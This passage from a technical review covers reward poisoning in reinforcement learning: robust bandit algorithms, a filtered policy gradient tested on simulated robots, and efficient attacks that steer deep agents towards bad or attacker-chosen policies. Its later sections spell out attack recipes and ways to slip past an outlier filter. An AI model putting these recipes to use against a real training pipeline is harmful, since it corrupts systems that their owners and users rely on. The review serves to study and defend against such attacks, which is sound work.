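| crUCB, modified | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 | 85.1 |

Against fixed attackers, the adversarially trained transformer had less than a third of the regret of either robust algorithm. Under random shifts the order almost reversed, with crUCB best and the adversarially trained transformer worst, so a test with random corruption alone would have favoured the wrong defence. Training against random corruption also gave weaker protection. Under an attacker trained against the plain transformer, a transformer trained only against random shifts had a regret of 40.3, compared with 24.1 for the adversarially trained one.

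The transformer lost its advantage against the adaptive attacker. Its regret was 88.1, about the same as crUCB's 85.1, and both figures had wide margins of error. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained another transformer against adaptive attackers, which lowered regret under that attack to 37.1 but raised regret without any attack to 21.3. This protection came from training against the same kind of attack, and no theorem guarantees it against other kinds.

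The gap was wider still in linear bandits with two features and ten actions. CRLinUCB, a robust linear algorithm, had a regret of 35.4 under its own attacker, and the ordinary algorithm it extends had 35.2. The transformer's regret stayed below 3. Part of this advantage comes from the transformer's training on tasks drawn from the same distribution, with the same ε and B. It could therefore ignore rewards that would be implausible in any of those tasks, whereas the baselines started each task with no prior training.

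### Where the test left the theorems behind

The attack broke the assumptions behind crUCB's guarantee, so these results do not contradict it. Niss and Tewari allow false rewards of any size and an adversary who knows the past and the future, but they require that at every moment, for every action, at most a fraction ε of the observed rewards is false. In the test, each reward was independently false with probability 0.4, so after one try of an action, there was a 40% chance that all of its data were false. The chance that the first rewards of all five actions were true was 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the attack violated the condition almost immediately in about 92% of runs.

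Keeping strictly to the condition would not have helped much. The guarantee holds only for a small enough ε, because the error bound for the trimmed mean contains a term that does not shrink with more data. At a noise level of 0.3, a trim of 40% at each end and 500 steps, this term is about 14.7, while the true averages all lie between 0 and 1. With a trim of 10% it is still 0.9. Niss and Tewari had milder contamination in mind, citing estimates that 2% to 30% of responses from paid online participants are of low quality.

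A rough calculation suggests how an attacker gets past the trimming. Suppose it pushes 40% of the best action's rewards far down. Trimming the lowest 40% removes all the corrupted rewards, but trimming the highest 40% removes two-thirds of the uncorrupted ones, leaving only the lowest third of them for the estimate. With noise of 0.3, their average is about 0.33 too low. The best of five actions leads the second best by only 1/6 on average, so the learner would come to prefer the wrong one. Playing the second-best action for all 500 steps would give a regret of about 83, close to crUCB's actual 82.5.

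Trimming did help at lower contamination. Under fixed attackers trained against the transformer, crUCB had a regret of 18.9 at ε = 0.1, compared with 28.8 for ordinary UCB and 14.1 for the transformer. At ε = 0.2, the regrets were 34.6, 51.6 and 17.5, respectively. The idea behind the theorem thus cut regret by about a third compared with ordinary UCB, even though the error bound is vacuous at these contamination levels.

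The other two baselines assume a limit on total corruption, C. Sasnauskas and colleagues put C at about 120 for ε = 0.4. With T = 500, the formula √T + C, which leaves out the number of actions, gives a regret bound of about 142. That is only a little better than choosing at random. At this level of attack, no bound of the kind described above could guarantee much.

The robust algorithms in the table were also not quite the ones the theorems describe. With its prescribed settings, robust Thompson sampling did worse than the ordinary version. The value recommended for unknown corruption led to a regret of about 49 with no attack, against 9 for ordinary Thompson sampling. Sasnauskas and colleagues got good results by setting its expected total corruption to 0.5, about 1/240 of the actual amount. CRLinUCB's regret on clean data was 111 at its prescribed setting and 2.9 after tuning. The researchers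 also changed crUCB, because the original gave a very low score to any action it had tried only once. The tuning was fair to the baselines, since it made them stronger, but it moved them away from the settings their guarantees rely on. On these short tasks, the worst-case caution the theorems require raised regret so much that the guaranteed versions were hardly usable.

Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test the algorithms of Lykouris and colleagues or Chen and colleagues, remarking that such work usually comes without practical implementations. For tasks with several steps, they used ordinary learners as baselines. On a 5 × 5 grid with two goals, the adversarially trained transformer earned a reward of 242 under an attacker trained against it. Natural policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, earned 229 under its own attacker after 100 episodes of training. In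 a 3D world with small camera images, the transformer earned 105 under attack and PPO, a popular deep learning method, earned 84, although nobody had trained an attacker against PPO.

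## Filtered policy gradient on simulated robots

Researchers have rarely adapted the algorithms behind these regret bounds to neural policies. Zhang and colleagues proved guarantees for policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly towards higher reward. They also built a neural version and trained it on simulated robots while corrupting 1% of the episodes. The guarantees are vacuous at that level of corruption, yet the neural version learned about as well as it did from clean data. However, the attack was simple, and there appears to be no published test of the neural version against a stronger one.

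The adversary follows the ε-contamination model and can insert false rewards of any size. The guarantees bound the gap in value between the best policy and the policy that the algorithm returns. With average rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, no policy can have a value above 100, so the gap cannot exceed 100.

### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

The two-warehouse argument from the previous section also applies here. Suppose a cart that reaches the packing station stays there and earns a reward of 1 at every step from then on, so that arriving is worth about 100. The corridor leads to the station half the time. The ramp leads there 49.5% of the time in one warehouse and 50.5% of the time in the other. In either warehouse, taking the wrong route lowers the chance of arriving by half a percentage point, which reduces the expected return by about 0.5.

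In the first warehouse, an adversary can make the ramp look as good as it is in the second by turning failure into success on 1% of the runs. The number of changes needed varies by chance, but at least half the time it stays within a budget of ε = 0.01, and the cart can then only guess which warehouse it is in. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for every algorithm there is a task on which, with probability at least 1/4, the gap is at least ε/(2(1 − γ)), which is 0.5 here.

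### Policy gradient as a series of regressions

In each round of the natural policy gradient method, the learner runs a batch of episodes with its current policy and takes from each one a state, an action and the total reward that followed. It fits a linear model to these totals by least squares to predict the value of any action from its features. It then multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηq), where q is the predicted value and η the learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If η = 1 and the predicted values are 0.9 for left and 0.6 for right, a cart that turned left half the time will turn left about 57% of the time in the next round.

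The adversary can influence the policy only through the regression, so the proof has to bound the regression's error. The gap is at most proportional to the square root of the average squared error in the predicted values.

If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the false totals are limited too, so a fraction ε of them can cause a squared error of at most order ε. The gap is then of order √ε. Ordinary natural policy gradient has this guarantee without added defence, which Zhang and colleagues call surprising. Its settings do not depend on ε, so the learner need not know how much of its data is false.

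When false rewards can be arbitrarily large, a single corrupted record can shift a least-squares fit by any amount. Filtered policy gradient therefore replaces least squares with SEVER, a robust fitting method that Diakonikolas and others published in 2019.

### How the filter finds false records

SEVER repeats five steps:

1. Fit the linear model to the remaining records by least squares.
2. For each record, compute the gradient of its squared error, which gives the direction and strength of that record's pull on the fit. Subtract the average gradient from each.
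3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most.
4. Score each record by the squared length of its centred gradient along that direction.
5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop and keep the fit. Otherwise, draw a cutoff at random between zero and the highest score, drop every record that reaches it, and return to step 1.

Suppose there is only one feature, always equal to 1, so the fit is an average. Of 100 runs, 99 have a total reward of 1 and one false run has −64. The fitted value is 0.35. The false run pulls it down with a gradient of size 128.7, and each of the other runs pulls it up with a gradient of size 1.3. Their scores are about 16,600 and 1.7. A random cutoff lands between the two scores 9,999 times in 10,000, and the filter then drops only the false run. The next fit is exactly 1, and the filter stops.

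Real records are noisier, so the filter will sometimes drop honest ones. The proof shows that while the variation is above the threshold, each pass removes, on average, at least as many false records as honest ones.

The filter can miss false records if the variance they add is comparable to that of the honest gradients. Suppose the honest gradients have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in some direction, and the filter stops once the variance is below 4. If 1% of the records are false, they can lie at most about 17 units away before the variance exceeds 4, which shifts the average by 0.17. In general, if a fraction ε of the records is false, those the filter misses can shift the average by an amount of order √ε. This leads to a squared prediction error of order √ε, and taking the square root gives a gap of order ε^(1/4).

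The filter also needs most of its data to be clean, and one step of the proof assumes that at most a sixteenth of the records are corrupted. An adversary can exceed any such limit in some rounds by concentrating its corruption budget on them. The proof counts those rounds as failures and uses the budget to bound how many there can be.

### The bounds in numbers

The guarantee for filtered policy gradient, leaving out constants, logarithms and an error that shrinks with more data, is

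gap ≤ √(Aκ(W² + σW)) · ε^(1/4) / (1 − γ)²,

where A is the number of actions, W limits the size of the fitted weights and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The remaining quantity, κ, is large if training rarely starts in situations that the best policy visits. If the best policy spends 10% of its time in some state and training starts there 1% of the time, κ is at least 10 in a table. The theorem assumes that someone supplies a starting distribution with a small κ, because the algorithm does not explore by itself.

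Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that does explore. It adds a reward bonus for directions in feature space that its earlier policies have seldom visited, so it doesn't need a good starting distribution. Its gap is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. This result applies to bounded false rewards, and choosing the algorithm's settings requires knowing ε.

The table gives each gap at ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, with every other free quantity set to 1. The largest possible gap is 100.

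| Result | False rewards allowed | Order of the gap | Gap in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Any size | ε | 0.5 |
| Natural policy gradient | Between 0 and 1 | √ε | 100 |
| Filtered policy gradient | Any size | ε^(1/4) | 4,500 |
| Exploring version | Between 0 and 1 | d²ε^(1/7) | Over 10¹³ |

The last figure is so large because the short formula leaves out the horizon, which enters the proof through a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, or 10¹² at this discount. The figure for natural policy gradient is too low, since the constants and horizon term in its proof raise it to at least 4,000.

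A gap of 4,500 is already 45 times the largest possible loss, and setting everything else to 1 makes the bound unrealistically small. With A = 1, the learner has only one action to choose from. The features have length at most 1, so predicted values can't exceed W, and a task with values as high as 100 needs W to be at least 100. With two actions and W = 100, the bound rises to about 450,000. Setting κ to 1 assumes that training starts in just the right places. Even with everything else set to 1, the bound falls below 100 only if the adversary corrupts fewer than one episode in 400 million.

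The data requirement is equally impractical. With two actions and W, κ and σ all equal to 1, the settings in the proof require nearly 10¹⁶ · d log d episodes to reduce the additional error to about 10.

The absence of d from the theorem's gap does suggest that the method might work with large models. The bound of Ye and colleagues from the previous section allows an average loss of about Hdε per episode when a fraction ε is corrupt. That rate is better in ε but gets worse with every added feature. In filtered policy gradient, adding features increases the amount of data needed but does not change the final gap, provided that W does not grow with them. In a table, W usually does grow, roughly as the square root of the number of state-action pairs.

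### From linear features to a robot's network

For the experiment, Zhang and colleagues put the filter into trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a deep learning relative of natural policy gradient that limits how far each update can change the policy. They trained it on six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a program learns to move jointed bodies such as a half-cheetah or a humanoid. The actions are continuous, so there are infinitely many, and the value functions are not linear in any known features. The learner also doesn't get a starting distribution that covers what a good policy will do.

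In the neural version, the features of a record are the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to every weight in the network, so d is the number of weights. TRPO solves the equivalent of the regression with conjugate gradient, an iterative method. The filter runs conjugate gradient, scores every time step as described above, drops the worst steps and runs conjugate gradient again.

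The theorem treats each episode as a single record, but the implementation treats each time step as one. It also replaces the theory's random cutoff with dropping a fixed share of the steps, which was simpler and worked better. By default, the filter makes four passes and drops a share of ε/2 in each, so it removes 2% of the data when ε is 1%, even if none of the data is false. The programmer therefore has to estimate ε in advance, which the proved version does not require. The algorithm also uses the remaining steps to train a second network, which estimates values, and to help check each update.

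The filter also needs a lot of memory. TRPO used 25,000 time steps per update, so a network with 100,000 weights would require a matrix of 2.5 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes at ordinary precision. Zhang and colleagues say this is an obstacle to using the method with large networks.

### Flipped rewards on six tasks

The attack reverses the sign of the rewards in the corrupted episodes and multiplies them by a constant δ. This is meant to reverse the direction of each update, so that training makes the policy worse. Zhang and colleagues corrupted 1% of the episodes, tried seven values of δ from 1 to 64 against each algorithm, and kept the most damaging value. They repeated every run with three random seeds.

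Plain TRPO failed completely under this attack on all six tasks, and δ = 64 was the most damaging value on each. The filtered version did as well as TRPO does on clean data, both with and without the attack. In a further demonstration at δ = 100, plain TRPO learned to make the half-cheetah run backwards, while the filtered version learned to make it run forwards.

The failure of plain TRPO matters because some tasks may be hard to poison whatever the learner does, an intrinsic robustness that *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studies in linear MDPs. If plain TRPO had also performed well, the filtered version's good results would be little evidence that the filter works. Encouragingly, the filter also did not reduce performance on clean data, unlike the robust bandit algorithms of the previous section at their prescribed settings.

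On Humanoid, the hardest of the six tasks, plain TRPO learned normally at δ = 1, 2 and 4. This fits the theorem that natural policy gradient can withstand false rewards of limited size. The filter kept its performance at every δ and caught a larger share of the false data as δ grew.

A rough calculation shows why the scale matters so much. Suppose 1% of episodes have their rewards flipped in sign and multiplied by δ, but are otherwise like the rest. The average reward is then multiplied by 0.99 − 0.01δ, which is 0.95 at δ = 4 and 0.35 at δ = 64, and becomes negative only when δ exceeds 99. Since the average at δ = 64 still has the right sign and about a third of its usual size, TRPO probably collapses largely because of the noise from a few very large rewards.

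A simpler defence might be to clip every reward to the task's normal range, which would turn an attack at δ = 64 into something close to δ = 1. Plain TRPO withstood an attack at δ = 1 on Humanoid. The experiment compared the filter only with plain TRPO, so it does not show whether the filter is better than clipping. It also did not test false transitions, which the theorem covers but clipping would not address.

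### The objection that flipping is a weak attack

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, objected that reward flipping is inefficient and that testing against weak attacks "can provide a false sense of security". Flipping every reward makes the worst policy look like the best, which would be devastating if the attacker had an unlimited budget. But the attacker must keep flipping the rewards of the bad actions it wants the agent to adopt, so it never stops using up its budget. Leaving those rewards alone and penalising the alternatives takes less corruption, because the agent soon stops trying the alternatives and the attacker rarely has to change a reward.

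In an appendix, Xu and colleagues tested flipping on two MuJoCo tasks with a budget of 1% of the training steps. They compared it with a baseline that adds a fixed amount to the reward at random moments. The learners were TD3, SAC and DDPG, all common deep learning methods for continuous actions. The table shows the score of the best policy each learner found during training.

| Task and learner | No attack | Random changes | Reward flipping |
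|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,502 | 3,482 | 3,157 |
| Hopper, SAC | 3,496 | 3,355 | 3,521 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 9,341 | 6,622 | 7,463 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,610 | 7,694 | 7,603 |

Flipping lowered the score by about a fifth at most and was no more effective overall than random changes. Corrupting the same share of steps, one of Xu and colleagues' own attacks cut TD3's score on Hopper to 159.

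This is weaker evidence against the robot experiment than it seems. The appendix tests a flip without scaling, which corresponds to δ = 1, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that plain TRPO withstands this on Humanoid. The flip that made TRPO fail was 64 times larger. The attack was also poorly timed. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the attacker flips the reward at every step until the budget runs out, which would put all the false rewards in the first 6,000 of 600,000 steps, before the agent has learned much. Their own attack could change a reward by up to 25 on Hopper, where a good policy earns about 4 per step, so some of its advantage over the flip may come from the size of the changes. Xu and colleagues did not run any attack against the filter.

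A narrower version of the objection still holds. An attack that ruins an undefended learner may be a poor test of a defence. Multiplying false rewards by 64 makes them more harmful to plain TRPO, but also easier for an outlier filter to detect. Zhang and colleagues did tune the attack against the filtered version, but they could vary only δ. The bandit tests by Sasnauskas and colleagues showed that a defence's ranking can depend heavily on the attack.

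### Attacks that would test the filter

An attacker who knows how the filter works could, for example, choose false rewards just small enough that their gradients stay within the spread of the honest ones and all point in the same direction. The theorem limits the damage for linear models, but the limit is vacuous at 1% contamination, so only an experiment can show how much such an attack would harm a network.

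Dropping a fixed share of the data is another possible weakness. At the default setting, the filter removes 500 of the 25,000 steps in a batch. A full episode on Hopper or HalfCheetah lasts 1,000 steps, so a single corrupted episode can put more false steps into a batch than the filter will drop. An attacker could overwhelm the filter by concentrating its budget on a few batches and leaving the rest clean. TRPO might contain the damage, because it limits how far each update can move the policy.

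The theorem can offer no protection when an attacker's budget is measured in steps instead of episodes. In Xu and colleagues' paper, the attacker may corrupt 1% of the steps, which allows ten false rewards in every 1,000-step episode. Every episode is then corrupt, so ε is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The neural filter may still work, because it evaluates each step separately.

Exploration may be the most serious gap between the theorem and the robot experiments. Xu and colleagues argue that poisoning succeeds when it stops the agent from trying good actions often enough. A filter can remove false records, but it can't supply uncorrupted records of actions the agent no longer takes. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming a starting distribution that covers the best policy's states, which the simulated robots did not have.

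Zhang and colleagues say they chose a simple attack because the best attack against a deep learner is hard to compute. But methods of searching for a better one existed. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which they cite, treats the choice of false rewards as a reinforcement learning problem and uses deep learning to find efficient attacks.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble from an attacker that adapts. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) studies a repeated contest in which the attacker learns how the defence behaves. It shows that defences which ignore the structure of the attack have regret that grows linearly with time, compared with a defender that always chooses the best setting in hindsight. A filter that drops the same share of data every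 time ignores that structure in much the same way, though the result is not about SEVER itself.

No known later work tests filtered policy gradient against a stronger or adaptive attack, or builds a version on PPO or SAC, which are both more widely used than TRPO. Zhang and colleagues left such versions as an open question. PPO has no regression step for the filter to replace, so a PPO version would have to apply SEVER to the gradients of PPO's own objective. SAC trains from a replay buffer, so a false reward that the filter misses once can be used again in later updates.

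## Reward poisoning of standard deep learning agents

Most people train deep reinforcement learning agents with an ordinary method such as PPO or SAC, which doesn't filter out false records. Nearly every theorem described so far covers false rewards, so if such an attack ruins these agents, the cause is the scale of the problem or the choice of algorithm. Xu and colleagues showed that changing 1% or 2% of the rewards can be enough to ruin an agent, even if the attacker knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works. More recent theory predicts fairly well which tasks an attacker can poison with little corruption, but only after someone has turned the task into a linear MDP.

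### A false task in which a bad policy looks best

The attacker sees each state, action and reward during training. It can change the reward on at most C training steps, by at most B on each. It knows which states and actions are possible but has too little memory and computing power to learn from past data. It aims to make the best policy the agent finds during training perform as badly as possible on the true task.

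The attacker invents a second reward function before training starts and reports its rewards in place of the true ones. The agent then trains on a different task with fixed rules, which any good algorithm will learn, so the attacker can predict the result without knowing the algorithm. The attack does harm if the best policy for the false task is bad at the true one. It requires changing few rewards if both tasks give the same rewards for that policy's actions, because the attacker has nothing to change once the agent has adopted the policy.

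If the attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the cart turns left, turning left appears to be worth 0.4, while turning right is still worth 0.6. A penalty of 0.2 would have no effect, because left would still look better at 0.7, and a penalty of 5 would have no more effect than 0.5. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in deep agents. Small penalties did little damage, larger ones did more, and the damage stopped growing once the penalty passed a certain size.

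Two attacks build on this idea, each using a randomly generated policy. Action evasion penalises the agent for choosing the same action as the random policy, and action inducing penalises it for choosing any other action. In a maze with a single route to the exit, action evasion is enough, because the random policy will probably pick the correct turn at some junction and the agent will learn to avoid it. Action inducing works better in an open field, because it teaches the agent to wander at random, whereas an agent that only avoids one direction at each point can still reach the exit. When actions are continuous, such as motor torques, two actions count as the same if they lie within a chosen distance of each other.

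An earlier attack on deep agents, described in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020), needed much more access. It assumed that the attacker knows the agent's update rule and sees a whole batch of data before choosing what to change. According to Xu and colleagues, that attack also takes more computation than the agent's own training. They adapted their attacks to the same setting and report more damage for less computation.

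### Returns with and without the attack

Xu and colleagues tested two variants of DQN (deep Q-network, which learns action values with a neural network) on four small control tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They tested DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO on four simulated robots. They ran each experiment ten times. They also limited the total change to the rewards in any one episode.

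The table shows the best policy's average score on Hopper, a one-legged robot, for each share of the 600,000 training steps that the attacker could corrupt.

| Learner and attack | No attack | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random changes | 3,502 | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,502 | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,502 | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
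| SAC, random changes | 3,496 | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,496 | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,496 | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

The sharp drop between 0.5% and 2% probably reflects how long the attacker's budget lasts. The agent tries penalised actions most often early in training. If the budget runs out at that stage, the agent receives the true rewards again and can recover. SAC may resist the attack better than TD3 because it keeps its actions random by design, which would use up the budget sooner. The results for SAC at 1% varied widely between runs, so the attack probably succeeded in some and failed in others.

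At least one of the two attacks worked on most of the other combinations of agent and task. Action evasion worked much better against DDPG on HalfCheetah, and action inducing worked better against a dueling DQN on MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. Both attacks failed in a few cases, including a dueling DQN on LunarLander. An attacker who already has a well-trained policy can do more damage with action evasion by using that policy instead of the random one, because the penalties then fall on good actions.

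Random changes were usually the weakest attack, as the theory predicts. If every episode has the same length, adding a fixed amount at random moments shifts every policy's expected total equally, so the best policy stays the best. But the changes also add noise, which this argument doesn't cover. In the reward-flipping comparison, random changes clearly lowered scores on HalfCheetah, although its episodes all have the same length. Occasional jumps of 42 in a reward that averages at most 12 seem to disrupt a neural network even when they favour no policy.

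Some of the attacks would be easy to notice. Across the eight tasks, the largest allowed change was about three to seven times the range of the average reward per step. In MountainCar the true reward is −1 at every step, so a penalty of 2.5 produces a reward of −3.5, which anyone reading the log would recognise as false. The agents that Xu and colleagues attacked had no defence against false rewards, not even clipping.

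### Why an efficient learner is easier to steer

The cost of the attack depends on how often the agent tries penalised actions. Xu and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − p, the agent learns a nearly optimal policy for any fixed task and departs from the best actions on at most a share δ of the T training steps. For tasks with a finite set of actions, they prove that the expected number of corrupted steps is at most

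(1 − p)δT + pT.

With δ = 5%, p = 1% and 80,000 steps, the limit is about 4,800 steps. An agent that learns faster has a smaller δ, so attacking it requires corrupting fewer steps. The theorem assumes a penalty large enough to make the intended policy best.

In the cart example, the share of runs the attacker must corrupt can become very small. With a penalty of 0.5, the false task has a gap of 0.2 between right and left. If the cart's regret on the false task is √T, it can turn left at most √T/0.2 times, which is 500 times in 10,000 runs (5%) and 5,000 times in a million runs (0.5%). Meanwhile, the cart loses 0.3 in true reward on nearly every run. A cart that kept turning left half the time would force the attacker to corrupt half the runs.

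An agent can discover the deception only by trying left when no penalty applies. An ordinary learner stops trying left because the evidence against it looks conclusive. A corruption-robust learner with a bound of √T + C is protected partly because it has to keep trying actions that look bad, such as left, for longer, in case the bad results came from an adversary with a budget of C.

Experiments on MountainCar support this explanation. After a few initial rounds of training, the agents rarely took the penalised actions. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attacks fail on LunarLander because the agent there does not learn as efficiently as they assume. In continuous tasks, the attacker may also have to change more rewards. If the agent's preferred action lies close to the penalised region, random exploration repeatedly moves it into that region, and the attacker must change the reward each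 time.

### Why tabular guarantees could not protect these agents

TD3 and SAC do not count visits to each state, and they have no confidence set or allowance for corruption. The tabular algorithms need a finite list of states, but each state in Hopper is 11 continuous numbers and each action is three. Dividing each number into ten intervals would give 10¹⁴ state-action pairs, and 600,000 steps of training would leave almost all of them untried.

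MountainCar is the most favourable case, because its state is only two numbers and it has three actions. A coarse 10 × 10 grid gives 100 states. One term in the bound of Wei and colleagues is S²A, which is 30,000 before including the factors for the horizon. Training lasts 400 to 800 episodes, so if the rewards in an episode sum to at most 1, the largest possible loss is 800, which makes the bound vacuous even without an attack.

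The size of the attack alone would not rule out a guarantee. On Hopper, changing 6,000 rewards by 25 each adds up to 150,000, about what the best policy earns in 38 episodes. Training lasts at least 600 episodes, so an ideal bound of √T + C, with no other factors, would limit the loss to about 62 episodes' worth of reward, or roughly a tenth of the total. TD3's best policy lost 95% of its score. Some of that difference may be unavoidable, because the lower bounds for linear problems grow with the number of features.

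Even the ideal bound would help only if C were the strong total, which counts only the changes the agent receives. Under the weak measure, a penalty of 25 in force throughout training adds up to 15 million, more than six times the maximum reward an agent could earn in Hopper.

Attackers faced a similar problem of scale. Xu and colleagues note that earlier methods for computing an attack also depended on the number of states and could need more computing power than the learner. They used an attack that may not be optimal but only requires storing a policy and comparing actions. A defence can make the same compromise, as the filter on simulated robots did, but it then loses its guarantee against untested attacks.

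### A test for whether a task can be poisoned

The attacks above try to make the agent learn any bad policy. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) showed that an attacker with a limited budget can also steer popular deep agents to a policy of its choice, again without knowing the algorithm or the environment. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues) gives an exact condition for when a small budget is enough to do this in a linear MDP.

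The attacker wants the learner to follow a target policy π†. A task is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of the T episodes while changing the rewards by a total amount that grows more slowly than T. Otherwise, the task is intrinsically robust, meaning that its structure forces the attacker to make larger total changes to the rewards.

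The test is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably. It looks for false reward parameters θ′ that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

1. Q′(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q′(s, a) + ε
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ′ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θ
3. the length of θ′ is at most √d

Here φ is the feature vector, θ holds the true reward parameters, and Q′ is the action value under the false rewards if the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The first two constraints apply at every step, in every state the target policy can reach at that step. The task is attackable exactly when the largest possible gap, ε*, is positive.

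The first constraint requires the target action to beat every other action a by at least ε. The second keeps the rewards for target actions unchanged, so the attacker alters rewards only when the agent takes another action. Xu and colleagues used the same principle to limit how much their attacks changed the rewards. The third keeps the false rewards within the size limit in the definition of a linear MDP.

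If ε* is positive, the amount of corruption the attack needs follows from the same calculation as for the cart. Each departure from the target adds at least ε* to the learner's regret on the false task, so the number of departures is at most that regret divided by ε*. Conversely, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues show that if ε* is not positive, a standard least-squares learner called LSVI-UCB resists every attack that uses little corruption. Their proof changes one setting of the learner to pull its parameters more strongly towards zero, by an amount that grows with the number of states.

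### Two actions, worked through

In a one-step version of the cart's trip, the average reward is 0.9 for left and 0.6 for right. The attacker wants the cart to turn right. In the first case, the learner keeps a separate entry for each action, so φ is (1, 0) for left and (0, 1) for right, and θ is (0.9, 0.6). The second constraint fixes the entry for right at 0.6. The third limits the length of θ′ to √2, so the entry for left can fall to −1.28. The largest gap is therefore 0.6 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the task is attackable. Even if false rewards could not go below zero, the gap would be 0.6.

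Now suppose the learner describes each action by one number, the chance of arriving, and learns a single parameter for the reward per arrival. The feature is 0.9 for left and 0.6 for right, and θ is 1. If the reward for right stays at 0.6, θ′ must also be 1, so left is still worth 0.9. The gap is −0.3, so the task is robust.

An attacker might try to get round this by reporting a reward of −F, for some large F, whenever the cart turns left. But every honest reward for turning right is also evidence that arriving is good. In a least-squares fit, the estimate of θ turns negative only if F times the number of left turns exceeds 0.4 times the number of right turns. The attacker must therefore change the rewards by a total of at least 0.4 for every right turn, whatever the size of F, and this total grows in proportion to the number of runs. Although sharing a parameter between actions can spread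 the effect of false data, here it protects the learner by letting honest rewards for right turns offset false rewards for left turns.

In the full three-step task, the cart receives its only reward at the packing station. The corridor also leads there, so the second constraint prevents the attacker from changing that reward. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker cannot lower the zero rewards along the way to the ramp, and the gap is again −0.3. If the attacker may report −0.5 for the left turn, the gap becomes 0.2 and the attack needs little corruption. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* had found a threshold of this kind for tabular tasks, and the convex program reproduces it.

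An attacker can still mislead some learners on a robust task, because the definition only requires that one no-regret learner resists. Suppose the attacker reports 0 at the station whenever the cart came by the ramp. A learner that keeps one value for the station will still prefer the ramp, because it leads there more often. A policy gradient method that credits the first turn with the total reward of the run receives 0 for left and 0.6 for right, and learns to turn right.

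### Linear versions of three simulated tasks

To apply the test to deep reinforcement learning, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues needed tasks with known linear features, so they used CTRL, a method based on SAC. CTRL trains neural networks to produce a feature map in which rewards and transitions are approximately linear. The features can be complicated functions of the state and action, so CTRL can represent tasks that are far from linear in their raw sensor readings.

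They did this for MountainCar, HalfCheetah and Pendulum. They obtained each target policy by training an agent on a copy of the task with a changed reward, then discarded the copy. The targets were to climb the opposite hill in MountainCar, to run backwards in HalfCheetah, and to hold the pendulum out sideways in Pendulum, where the agent is meant to swing it upright and balance it.

Each of the three tasks could turn out vulnerable or robust, because CTRL's training is random and different runs produced different features, some with a positive gap and some without. For each task, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues collected 100 vulnerable versions and 100 robust ones and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the total amount of poisoning levelled off over time, as it should in an efficient attack, and whether the agent learned the behaviour the attacker wanted.

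| Task | Vulnerable: cost levelled off | Vulnerable: agent learned the target | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: agent did not learn the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were right in most cases, and more reliable for vulnerable versions than for robust ones. Depending on the task, the agent learned the attacker's behaviour in 7% to 12% of the versions that the test had classified as robust. These errors matter more to a defender than the opposite kind, because a defender who relies on the result might leave out other protection.

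The failures on robust versions may also partly reflect the choice of attack. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used one attack that is given the linear model, one that estimates it, and the targeted attack of Xu and Singh as a baseline. The first two derive their false rewards from convex programs like the one in the test, so their poor results when no positive gap exists are unsurprising. Failure of the baseline would be more independent evidence, but the summary percentages do not separate the three attacks.

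The attack that estimates the model steers the agent for about √T episodes while it gathers data, then switches to penalising departures from the target. The total change it makes to the rewards is guaranteed to be at most of order d^1.5 · H^2.5 · S · T^0.75. With ten features (d), ten steps per episode (H) and 100 states (S), this bound is lower than the total from changing every reward by the full amount only when T exceeds 10²⁰ episodes. Attackers' guarantees can therefore be as vacuous as defenders', but an attack can succeed without a useful guarantee.

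### What a robust result does not cover

The test covers one target policy at a time. An attacker who would accept any bad policy can look for one with a positive gap. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to a set of targets that visit the same states, but targets that lead to different states need separate tests. Using the test to rule out every harmful policy for a simulated robot would be impractical.

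A defender could in principle train several feature maps and keep one that is robust against a particular target according to the test. This works only if the attacker cannot influence how the features are trained. In the experiments, CTRL learned its features before the attack began, but an ordinary deep agent learns them from the data the attacker is poisoning.

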